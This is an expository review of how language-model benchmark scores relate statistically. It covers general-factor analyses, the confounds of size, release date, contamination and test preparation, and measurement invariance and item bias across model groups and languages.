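### Six structures tested on more than 4,000 models

The most thorough test uses answers to individual items. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models submitted to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025. The leaderboard ran every model on the same six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, hard mathematics problems, IFEval (following precise instructions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). As a result, few results are missing, and all the models were tested with the same set-up.

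Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures by how well each reproduced the correlations between items. Fitting all the items at once would have been impractical, so they repeated the comparison on hundreds of random samples of items. They also tested how well each structure predicted answers left out of the fitting. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the median over the samples.

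| Structure | What produces the scores | CFI | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | A separate ability for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | A single ability | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Second-order | An ability for each benchmark, all driven by a general one | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | An ability for each benchmark, free to correlate | 0.76 | 0.55 |
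| Bifactor | A general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Assuming independent abilities gives a very poor CFI, because it implies that success on one benchmark is unrelated to success on another. Adding a single general factor to a model of unrelated items improves the fit far more than any later refinement. But one factor is not enough, since the bifactor model does better on both measures. The two structures with freely correlated abilities fit the correlations well but predict new answers barely better than chance, probably because their extra freedom went into fitting quirks of the particular samples.

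The bifactor model is only slightly better at predicting answers, 0.91 against 0.87. Some of its better fit also comes from its flexibility alone. To measure how much, Hardy and colleagues shuffled the benchmark labels at random, so that each "benchmark" became an arbitrary group of items, and fitted the models again. In their pooled estimates, the one-factor model had a CFI of 0.76 and the bifactor model 0.84. With shuffled labels, the bifactor model still reached 0.80, so almost half of its advantage in fit did not depend on what a benchmark's items have in common.

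None of the six structures reaches the conventional threshold of 0.95. On another standard measure of fit, even the single factor just meets the usual threshold. Hardy and colleagues caution that researchers developed these thresholds for studies with a few hundred test-takers and fewer than 30 items. Comparing the structures is more informative than checking whether any of them meets a threshold.

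Even under the best structures, some pairs of items remained correlated, which violates local independence. One possible cause is a tendency that has little to do with the ability being tested but affects many items across several benchmarks, such as how reliably a model puts its answer in the required format. The yes-or-no puzzles that Luo and colleagues studied are an extreme case. All six structures also overpredicted how closely items from IFEval and MuSR were related. Hardy and colleagues suspect that some of the training that improves instruction following makes models slightly worse at MuSR's looser kind of reasoning.

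#### Who submitted the model

Hardy and colleagues also divided the variation in benchmark scores by source. The largest part, 43%, arose because some benchmarks are harder than others, which doesn't affect how models rank. The contributor, meaning mainly the Hugging Face account that submitted the model, accounted for 8.6%, more than the model's architecture (4.2%) or the type of tuning and deployment (1.9%). The contributor's share rises to about 15% when the differences in difficulty are excluded.

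Differences between contributors are not a measure of cheating, because contributors also differ in their training data, computing power and tuning methods, and some make better models. A single scale depends more on whether a model's advantages carry over from one benchmark to the next. When the published components are added up, about 27% of the variation comes from the contributor, architecture and deployment type, alone or combined, in ways that hold across all six benchmarks. Another 15% comes from the same characteristics combined with a particular benchmark, and 15% is unexplained. So a little under half of the variation that can affect a ranking on one benchmark is general. Averaging over several benchmarks raises that share, since the benchmark-specific parts partly cancel.

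The order at the top was much less stable than the order overall. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard with a ranking on the general factor that also took account of model size, tuning and contributor. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1% of the new ranking. Some of this change must come from the adjustments, which pull a model that far outperforms others of its size and origin back towards them. Even so, the result is a reason not to read much into first place on a leaderboard, however strong the general factor is.

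The 4,000 submissions were all downloadable models, and many were modified copies of the same few base models, so they provide far fewer than 4,000 independent observations. Hardy and colleagues add that in studies of people, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor, and nobody has yet established whether they do so for language models.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

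Burnell and colleagues report three factors, Haznitrama and colleagues report one, and Epoch AI reports one and a doubtful second. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number found depends on the models in the sample, the tests they took and the rule the researchers used to count factors.

Correlations between benchmarks depend strongly on the range of models included. Suppose two tests correlate at only 0.3 among models released in the same year. If we pool models from several years, during which scores on both tests rose together, and this progress adds three times the within-year variance, the correlation rises to (0.3 + 3)/(1 + 3), or about 0.83. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings on a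 benchmark that includes only models from the past year can differ more from those on other benchmarks. Which models are current also matters, since the first factor weakened after reasoning models arrived.

Factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, so it also misses any ability that doesn't vary, either because every model has it or because none does. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate AI models on 18 abilities defined in advance, raise this as one of their main objections to discovering abilities by factor analysis. They argue that human abilities have a stable structure across generations, while the population of AI models changes every few months. A factor analysis of 2023 models could have missed an ability that separates today's models, because no model had it yet.

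The choice of tests matters for a similar reason. Burnell and colleagues could find a language-modelling factor because they had several tests of next-token prediction, which most later studies left out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the image version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Including several tests like this one in a set of benchmarks would probably produce a second factor that can't be found without them.

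The ADeLe Team go further and call it inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged, meaning that they excel at some tasks and do poorly at others that look no harder. This objection counts against the view that the general factor explains everything, but a factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves 25% unexplained, which is enough for a good deal of jaggedness.

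Researchers can disagree about the number of factors even when their data look similar. In *One Capability or Many*, the first component explains 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis keeps a single factor. A second factor would have needed an eigenvalue above 1, which means explaining more than 40% of the variance left over by the first. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first component explains almost 70%, and up to three components pass the same kind of test. The paper therefore uses three dimensions to predict how models will do on new items, although two dimensions predicted better in some experiments and more than three did in others.

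## What the general factor stands for

Benchmark scores share a large general factor, but this doesn't show that one ability produces them, which is the second premise of the argument for one scale. Psychologists call the statistical summary psychometric g and its supposed cause psychological g. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) treats the summary as well established and the cause as much more controversial. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies the same distinction to language models.

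### Four accounts of the same correlations

Charles Spearman treated a test score as the sum of a general factor and a factor specific to that test, and he thought of the general factor as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists proposed processing speed, working memory or brain size as its cause. All three probably matter, but none is widely accepted as the single cause. The equivalent for AI would be one ability, perhaps reasoning, that every benchmark requires and that some models have more of than others.

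Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. In his sampling model, the mind has a great many small abilities, and each test draws on some of them.

Suppose there are 100 independent skills, each with a variance of 1. Every test uses a random 50 of them, and the score is their sum, so its variance is 50. Two tests will share about 25 skills. Only these shared skills make the two scores vary together, so the covariance is about 25 and the correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5. All the tests correlate positively even though the skills are independent.

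With twelve such tests, the first principal component would cover about 54% of the variance, within the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. The number of skills two tests share would vary by chance, mostly between 20 and 30, so the correlations would mostly range from about 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling error alone produces that much spread in a study of 200 people, so a one-factor model would appear to fit. The factor would be useful even though no single ability was responsible for it. The sum of the twelve scores would correlate at about 0.96 with the total of all 100 skills, so high scorers would be more skilled overall.

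Van der Maas and colleagues list three main objections to Thomson's model. First, some very narrow tests depend heavily on the general factor, although a narrow test should sample few abilities. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while tests that look similar, such as repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although the model predicts a general decline. The second objection also has some force for AI. In the example, the correlation between two tests equals the fraction of skills they share, so a science exam and a programming test that correlate at 0.87 would have to share 87% of their skills.

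More test scores may not settle what the general factor stands for. *Measuring mental capacity* compares Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds them statistically indistinguishable, even though they describe the brain very differently. Tredoux (2025), however, thinks Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and notes in *A gaggle of g's* that Thomson himself disavowed any claim that the mind physically works as the model describes.

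Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third account, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. Better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology. If biologists found that lakes with clean water also had more fish and more plant species, they could explain the pattern by the effects that the parts of a lake have on each other, without assuming a hidden "lake quality".

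With two abilities, x₁ and x₂, the model works as follows. Each has its own limit, K₁ or K₂, set by biological resources, and each gets a boost of M times the level of the other. Growth stops when

x₁ = K₁ + M·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M·x₁

Solving the two equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + M·K₂)/(1 − M²), and the same for x₂ with the limits swapped, so both final levels depend on both limits. If the limits are independent and vary equally from person to person, the two final levels have a correlation of 2M/(1 + M²), which is 0.8 when M is 0.5. Something similar could happen as a language model trains, since a model that reads better can learn more mathematics from the same textbook.

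The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. It resembles Thomson's model, except that most tests require a few general processes, such as controlling attention, which act as bottlenecks. A person who can't keep a math problem in mind will fail it however much mathematics they know. A language model that loses track of long instructions would do badly on many unrelated benchmarks.

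All four accounts predict positive correlations, but they differ about what happens when someone changes a test-taker:

| Account | Why scores correlate | Effect of improving one narrow skill |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | One ability contributes to every test | Only tests of that skill improve |
| Sampling | Tests share many small skills | Every test that uses the skill improves a little |
| Mutualism | Skills help one another grow | Other skills improve too, given further development |
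| Process overlap | Most tests need the same few processes | Little changes elsewhere, unless the skill is one of those processes |

Developers change models all the time, so which account is right has practical consequences for AI.

### Model size and the structured capabilities model

Unlike people, language models have a known design feature that strongly predicts their scores, the number of adjustable internal connections (parameters). Kearns suspected that earlier studies had mistaken the effect of model size for a general ability. He used Open LLM Leaderboard results for 4,395 models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when he removed the part of each score predicted by the logarithm of model size, so size accounts for some of the shared pattern, but most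 of it remains.

Kearns's structured capabilities model builds size into the factor model. An ordinary factor model estimates capabilities from scores alone. In his version, each capability is partly a function of size, and the capabilities in turn determine the scores, with room for error. He also replaced the usual straight-line relationship between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing. He fitted five factors with and without each change. These are the largest factors' shares of the variance that the subtasks have in common:

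| Version | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72% | 16% | – |
| S-shaped curve, without size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| S-shaped curve, with size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was an illusion, best explained as a stand-in for size. But his results suggest that it disappeared because of the S-shaped curve. The 72% factor had already split up in the version with that curve and no information about size, and adding size barely changed the factors' shares. There may also still be a general factor behind the three factors, since they could correlate with one another and all rose with size.

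Adding size improved the model on a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity. This is good evidence that size helps predict scores, but it doesn't show that the general factor is only size, and Kearns says his model can't support causal conclusions.

His prediction test is better evidence of how much size explains. He left out one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and fitted their relationship to the missing subtask using the lowest 80% of its scores. Then he predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for his model and 1.473 for a rival method based on principal components. That difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. Size alone did much worse, with an error of 3.561. If the general factor were only a stand-in for size, size should have predicted the missing scores about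 as well as the other subtasks did.

Size also explains less among larger models. Ilić and Gignac found that their narrower factor, for knowledge and reading, rose sharply with size up to about 10 to 15 billion parameters but was essentially unrelated to size beyond 45 billion. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the effects of size from those of model family. Families that are better at one group of tasks than expected for their size tend to be better at others too, which implies that a developer's methods can improve several skills at once.

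The factor could reflect a real capability even if it correlated perfectly with size. Bigger networks may score higher because their size makes them more capable. If so, controlling for size would remove much of the real difference between models, just as controlling for nutrition would remove real differences in people's heights.

### Release date and near-copies

When developers keep parameter counts secret, release date is the obvious alternative to model size, because Epoch AI warns that mixing old and new models strengthens the correlations between benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many*, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the part of each benchmark score that a steady trend over time could predict lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 model configurations, the 95% interval for this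 drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop or a large one.

Adjusting for release date, like adjusting for size, removes real progress along with anything misleading. Newer models have better data and training methods, and a leaderboard can't separate the effect of those improvements from the effect of release date. Someone choosing between two current models can avoid the problem by checking how well the factor distinguishes models released within a few months of each other.

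Near-copies of the same model can also inflate the general factor. In an extreme case, a table might contain hundreds of slightly modified versions of two base models. Nearly all the scores would then cluster around two points, and since two points always lie on a line, most benchmarks would appear to correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively. If one base model were better at everything, the table would have a huge general factor based on a single comparison.

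In practice, copies don't seem to cause the factor. Ilić and Gignac removed most of them and still found high correlations. *One Capability or Many* counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate rows, and keeping one row per base model raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%. Adjusting for date then lowered the share by 24.1 points, a larger drop than before, but still left it at about 66%.

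### Shared data and training towards the tests

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* raises the possibility that scores correlate because developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and not because of a shared mechanism. Correlations come from differences between models, so text that every model has learned equally well can't explain them. Shared data could produce a general factor if some models learned more from it than others, which is close to saying that those models are more capable. It could also produce one if some models had seen the answers to many tests and others had not.

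*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the pretraining data of base models, and that models contain traces of hidden tests after post-training. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a music-harmony task, the model gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the instructions did not contain them.

Developers can also train models on problems similar to those in a benchmark, even when the benchmark itself hasn't leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family may look better than another only because it was trained on more of these problems. Competition encourages this training, and *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that current benchmarks create a contest with no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever strategies developers choose, at least one of them could gain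 by changing its own.

Preparing models for benchmarks could create a general factor or hide one. A developer that prepares its models for every benchmark will raise all their scores together. But if one developer concentrates on coding tests and another on science questions, the coding and science rankings will differ more than the models' underlying abilities do.

An experiment can tell these apart by giving every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned each of 61 models on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks before testing it, which produced 1,464 tuned models. Two benchmarks typically ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the extra training and about 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component's share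 of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and it reached 93% among Qwen models alone.

Unequal practice had therefore hidden part of the general factor in these models. This is stronger evidence than a leaderboard correlation because the researchers changed the models' preparation themselves. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar results without a training set, using one sample question and then reinforcement learning on the test questions. After this preparation, two mathematics benchmarks that had ranked the models differently gave much more similar rankings.

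Zhang and colleagues also found that the general factor rose with the amount of computing power used in pretraining. The perplexity of the base models, a measure of how badly they predict text, predicted how they ranked after fine-tuning. The two rankings agreed on about 89% of pairs of models. The general factor in this group may therefore largely reflect how much the models learned in pretraining.

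This finding is less certain for today's leading systems. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and none were reasoning models. They also covered a wide range of ability, since some dated from the GPT-2 era. Perplexity was a much weaker guide among models already tuned to follow instructions. The experiment also measures what a model could do after practice, while users and safety evaluators often need to know what it can do now.

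### Ranking without a cause

An index can be useful even if nobody knows what causes the correlations behind it. *One Capability or Many* tested this with four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as handling banking requests. It predicted scores on each one from the other eleven benchmarks in the set. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the predicted score, compared with 46% for release timing and scale. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. A buyer who only wants to know which models will probably do well on similar work could use the average without deciding between Spearman's and Thomson's explanations.

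This works as long as new models resemble the old ones. Suppose a new training method improves 20 of the 100 skills in Thomson's example by one unit each. Scores on a test that uses 15 of those 20 skills rise by 2.1 standard deviations, while scores on a test that uses 5 rise by 0.7. A forecaster who assumed that the two would keep rising together would badly overestimate the second. If a single ability determined both scores and the new method had raised it, they would have risen equally. A forecaster can't tell from past correlations which of these will happen.

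Some evidence suggests that reasoning models caused a change of this kind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looked at four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90, and the first component explained 92% of the variance. Among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared, the figures were 0.43 and 64%. But the later group contained only four models, and some of the benchmarks had become too easy to separate them, which also weakens correlations. The general factor didn't vanish. *One Capability or Many* found an average rank correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard.

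A single score is therefore best justified when it compares models built in similar ways. It is least justified just after a new method arrives, when there are too few models built with it to re-estimate the correlations.

### Differences between models and the structure of one model

Even if the general factor held up for every new model, it would describe differences between models and need not correspond to anything inside any one of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) discusses a similar divide in psychology, between a tradition that studies the general mechanisms of thought and one that studies how people differ.

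A correlation across people can have the opposite sign from the relationship within one person. For example, people who type faster tend to make fewer errors because they have had more practice, but a person who types faster than usual makes more errors.

The same reversal may happen in language models. Hardy and colleagues suspect that some training on instructions makes a model slightly worse at reasoning about long stories. A factor analysis of many models could still find that those better at following instructions are also better at this reasoning, and a developer who relied on it would wrongly expect the training to improve both.

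Factor analysis detects only what varies between models, so it can also fail to detect a mechanism that all of them need, such as one for copying names from a question into an answer. To find out whether a model's coding and chemistry skills depend on the same internal mechanisms, researchers need to experiment on that model, for example by disabling part of the network and retesting both skills.

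## What measurement invariance requires and how it is tested

A general factor among AI models does not show that the tests work alike for every kind of test-taker, which is the third premise of the argument for one scale. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare people of different sexes, countries or generations. They call a test invariant if, for every level of ability and every group,

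f(scores | ability, group) = f(scores | ability)

where f is the distribution of scores and the vertical bar means "given". Once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing the group should not change the scores we expect. The groups may still differ in ability, as Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, point out. One group can average 60 and another 50 on an invariant test, provided that members with equal ability have the same chance of each score.

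*Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with tests designed for people, calls invariance necessary for valid comparisons between populations, including comparisons between language models and humans.

### Four levels of invariance

A factor model's intercept, loading and error term can each differ between groups, so researchers test them in a fixed order for equality across groups. Each level in the table also requires the equalities in the levels above it.

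| Level | What must also be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests depend on which factors | Whether the tests group together in the same way |
| Metric | Loadings | How much ability varies within each group |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average ability, and individuals from different groups |
| Strict | Error variances | The chance of reaching a particular score |

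Equal loadings are not enough for comparing averages. Suppose groups A and B take two tests with loadings of 10 and intercepts of 50, except that group B's intercept on the second test is 60. Ignoring error, one member of each group would score as follows:

| | Ability | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of A | 0.5 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Member of B | 0.2 | 52 | 62 | 57 |

The member of B is less able but has the higher average. Anyone who assumed equal intercepts would infer an ability of 0.7 from that average of 57. Adding tests helps only if their intercepts are the same in both groups. With nine tests like test 1 and one like test 2, the member of B would average 53, and the order would be right.

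Factor analysis of either group alone can't detect the error, because adding 10 points to everyone's score on one test leaves all the correlations within the group unchanged. Good internal consistency, meaning that answers to related questions agree, doesn't guarantee invariance either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a case where language models' answers to a human personality questionnaire looked consistent but fitted the human factor model very badly.

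Error variances matter when a decision depends on a cut-off, because test-takers with equal ability and equal intercepts can still have different chances of reaching it. Suppose two test-takers both have an expected score of 55 and the cut-off is 60. If their errors are normally distributed with standard deviations of 5 and 10, their chances of reaching the cut-off are 16% and 31%.

### How researchers test the intercepts

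Researchers fit a series of factor models to all the groups at once, each requiring one more set of parameters to be equal across the groups. If requiring equal intercepts makes the fit much worse than chance would explain, they reject scalar invariance.

The loadings make this check possible because, if two groups differ only in ability, the gap between their averages on each test should equal that test's loading times the difference in ability. With loadings of 10, 8 and 5, a one-unit difference in ability should produce gaps of 10, 8 and 5 points. If the gaps are instead 10, 8 and 12, the simplest explanation is that the third test's intercept is 7 points higher for the higher-scoring group. Researchers can let that intercept differ and compare the groups using the other tests, as long as enough of those work the same way in both groups.

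Researchers can't tell from an unequal intercept alone what caused it. Wicherts and Dolan give the example of three mathematics tests, one of which also requires language ability. A group with weaker language skills will do worse on that test than its mathematical ability predicts.

Whether such a difference counts as bias depends on what the test is meant to measure. In Dutch and Spanish studies of an adult IQ test, men scored higher on general knowledge than their verbal comprehension predicted. That is bias if the aim is to measure verbal comprehension, but it may be a real difference if the aim is to measure general knowledge. Similarly, if all of one developer's models were better at coding than their general ability predicted, a coding benchmark would be biased as a measure of general ability, but the advantage would still matter to a buyer looking for a coding model.

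Many psychologists have tested for invariance without testing whether intercepts are equal. Wicherts and Dolan cite a review of 110 invariance studies published in 2005, of which only 27 tested intercepts. 69 of the studies concluded in their abstracts that invariance held, but only 16 of those could rule out unequal intercepts.

Leaving out intercepts can change the conclusion. An earlier study of the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children, found equal loadings and little bias against children from immigrant families. Wicherts and Dolan re-analysed it with intercepts included and concluded that the bias was quite severe.

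### The precedent of rising IQ scores

Average IQ scores rose from one generation to the next during much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. The rise means that people became more intelligent only if the tests measured intelligence in the same way for both generations.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked this with five tests. They used original Dutch data on an adult IQ test (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and the RAKIT (1982 to 1993), and re-analysed results from two earlier studies. They concluded that invariance between generations did not hold, meaning that on some but not all subtests, people of equal ability would get different scores depending on their generation.

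This finding undercut the claim that intelligence had risen as much as the scores. Some of the gains must have come from something other than the abilities the tests were supposed to measure, such as skills specific to one subtest or greater familiarity with that kind of question. Intelligence may still have risen, because a real increase can happen alongside a change in the tests' intercepts.

Measuring trends in AI capability depends on the same assumption. If developers prepare new models for an old benchmark better than they prepared earlier models, the new models will score higher than earlier models of equal ability, and a trend line will exaggerate the progress.

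### Differential item functioning and anchor items

Invariance can also fail for a single item. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of success on it depending on their group. In uniform DIF, the item's difficulty differs between groups, so the same group has the advantage at every level of ability. In non-uniform DIF, the item's discrimination differs, so the size of the advantage, and sometimes its direction, changes with ability.

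The table gives the chance of success on an item that has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 for group A.

| Ability | Group A | Group B, if difficulty is 1 | Group B, if discrimination is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 88% |

If a test item has a higher difficulty for group B than for group A, members of B are at a disadvantage at every ability level. When the item's discrimination is higher for B instead, weak members of B do worse than equally able members of A, and strong members do better.

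A simple comparison of success rates can't detect DIF, because one group may just be more able. Researchers therefore use anchor items, which they assume work alike in both groups. A common version of the test has four steps:

1. Estimate every item's difficulty separately in each group, setting each group's average ability to zero.
2. Compare the anchors. If their average difficulty is 0.2 in group A and 0.9 in group B, group B is 0.7 units less able.
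3. Subtract 0.7 from every difficulty estimated in group B, which puts both groups on one scale.
4. Test whether each remaining item still differs by more than chance would explain.

For example, an item with a difficulty of 0.5 in group A and 2.0 in group B is 1.5 units harder for B. The difference in ability accounts for 0.7 of this, and the remaining 0.8 is DIF.

The accuracy of the result depends on the anchors. If every anchor is half a unit easier for group B than it should be, B will seem half a unit more able than it is, and every fair item will seem half a unit too hard for B.

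### Why the test needs an assumption

Ability and difficulty enter the IRT curve only through their difference, so making every item one unit harder for group B has exactly the same effect on B's scores as making everyone in B one unit less able. Adding more items or test-takers can't separate these possibilities. To measure the gap in ability between the groups, researchers have to assume that some items work the same way in both groups, but they can't check that assumption without already knowing the gap.

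The two-test example has the same problem. Suppose group A averages 50 on both tests, while group B averages 50 on the first and 60 on the second. Assume that all loadings are 10 and group A's average ability is zero. Each row below would produce these averages:

| Group B's average ability | B's intercept, test 1 | B's intercept, test 2 | Ability of the B member who scored 52 and 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
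| 0 | 50 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 1.2 |

The member of A had an ability of 0.5, so the member of B is weaker in the first row and stronger in the other two. The order in the original example was wrong only because of the assumption that the second test was the biased one.

With more tests, researchers can look for the explanation that requires the fewest biased tests. If nine of ten tests imply the same gap between two groups, researchers would suspect that the tenth is biased. This inference can fail if the nine share a bias, for instance because one group's developers trained on that style of question. In the factor model, biases exactly proportional to the loadings would be indistinguishable from a difference in ability.

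Researchers can apply the same reasoning to items through a procedure called purification. They begin with many items as anchors, discard those with the most DIF, and repeat the analysis with the rest. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) uses three rounds of purification on language models. Purification removes items that differ from the majority, but it can't detect a bias that most items share. Evidence that the anchors are unbiased has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how people wrote the items or what data the models were trained on.

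### An anchor test across languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied the anchor method to translated benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave 102 language models the 250 school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages. They also gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven languages. All the models were downloadable and had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

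The groups in this study are languages. The same models took every version, but ability can still differ between groups, because a model may be much worse at solving problems in Swahili than in English. Dhar and colleagues therefore used anchor items instead of matching on ability. They ranked the items by difficulty in each language and chose as anchors the quarter whose ranks varied least between languages. For MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test against English.

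| Benchmark | Items with DIF, average | Range across languages | Average shift in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 |

A shift of 1.14 units changes the odds of success by a factor of about three. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of success by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty, and by about 38 points among items with significant DIF.

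Swahili accounts for much of the Global MMLU average: 69% of its tested items had DIF, compared with an average of 24% for the other five languages. For MGSM, the 48.3% figure excludes the anchor items. If none of those have DIF, about 36% of the whole benchmark does.

These figures are strong evidence that translation doesn't shift every item equally, but they can't rule out an additional shift that affects the anchors too. If Swahili wording made every problem one unit harder, the difficulty ranks would stay the same, and the analysis would treat the whole shift as lower ability in Swahili.

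Some of the reported DIF may also come from the choice of IRT model. The test assumed that all items have the same discrimination. Suppose that, in both languages, one item has a discrimination of 2 and the rest have 1, and that the models' ability is one unit lower in Swahili. Their odds of success fall by a factor of 7.4 on the first item and 2.7 on the others. An IRT model with equal discriminations can fit the larger drop only by treating that item as harder in Swahili, so the item appears to have DIF when it has none. Letting discrimination vary improved the fit in all 53 of the study's data sets, so this could be a problem, especially for languages in which the models did badly.

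Dhar and colleagues tested only for uniform DIF, because they found no set of items with stable discriminations to use as anchors. The rank correlation between MGSM items' discriminations in two languages averaged only 0.10. Within one language, the correlation between random halves of the models averaged 0.61, so imprecise estimates explain only part of the disagreement. Non-uniform DIF is probably common too, but this study does not show how common.

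The results by subject are harder to interpret. Science questions kept their difficulty ranks across languages better than other questions, so Dhar and colleagues concluded that science questions are more stable. But the DIF test flagged 45% of items in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, compared with 24% in the humanities. Both findings could be correct if the technical questions varied more in difficulty, because a large shift in a question's difficulty would then change fewer ranks.

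Differential item functioning (DIF) across languages does not necessarily change how models rank within one language, since every model answers the same translated items. Dhar and colleagues used item difficulties from one language to choose half of the items, then ranked models on that half in another language. For models left out of the fitting, the median correlation between this ranking and the ranking on the full benchmark was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. DIF is a bigger problem for measuring how much ability a model loses when it switches from English to Swahili.

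The study suggests retranslating or removing the affected items. Retranslating would help if the old translation was ambiguous or awkward, but it would help less if the models hadn't learned some of the Swahili words, because the DIF would then reflect a real gap in their language ability.

### What makes AI data difficult

DIF tests require data on which items each test-taker got right. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation requires this item-level data. Researchers could use the ECI's benchmark totals to check whether a whole benchmark favours one group of models, but not to find the items responsible.

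Even with item-level data, a DIF test can flag many fair items if the data set includes near-copies of the same model. Suppose it contains 100 models, made up of ten nearly identical versions of each of ten base models. Treating them as 100 independent models would make the standard errors too small by a factor of about three, so a difference that chance produces a third of the time would look like a one-in-600 event.

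Zheng and Yang reduce this problem by keeping at most five models per family from each account. They also put all of an account's models in the same half of the data, so that one half can serve as a check on the other. But two accounts can still upload modified copies of the same Llama model, so the halves are not fully independent.

Another problem is that standard methods often assume abilities follow a normal distribution, with most test-takers near the middle. AI models may instead form clusters, such as a group of small models and a group of much stronger ones. If every weak model fails an item and every strong one passes, the item's difficulty could be almost anywhere between the clusters. An item that works the same way in two model families could then get different difficulty estimates because the families cluster differently.

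Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied these problems in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* using simulated data, so they could compare estimates with known true values. They based the simulations on six language-model benchmarks and tested four estimation tools under 18,000 sets of conditions. The classical tools sometimes could not handle benchmarks with very many items. The tools that could handle them gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. An apparent difference between two groups may therefore come from the estimation method rather than the items.

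The last difficulty is that a missing dimension can look like DIF, a problem that more data would not solve. Suppose an item requires both mathematics and the ability to read diagrams. Two model families are equally good at mathematics, but one reads diagrams better. If the analysis includes only mathematical ability, the item will seem to favour that family even when mathematical ability is equal. The statistics would look the same if the item's answer had leaked into that family's training data.

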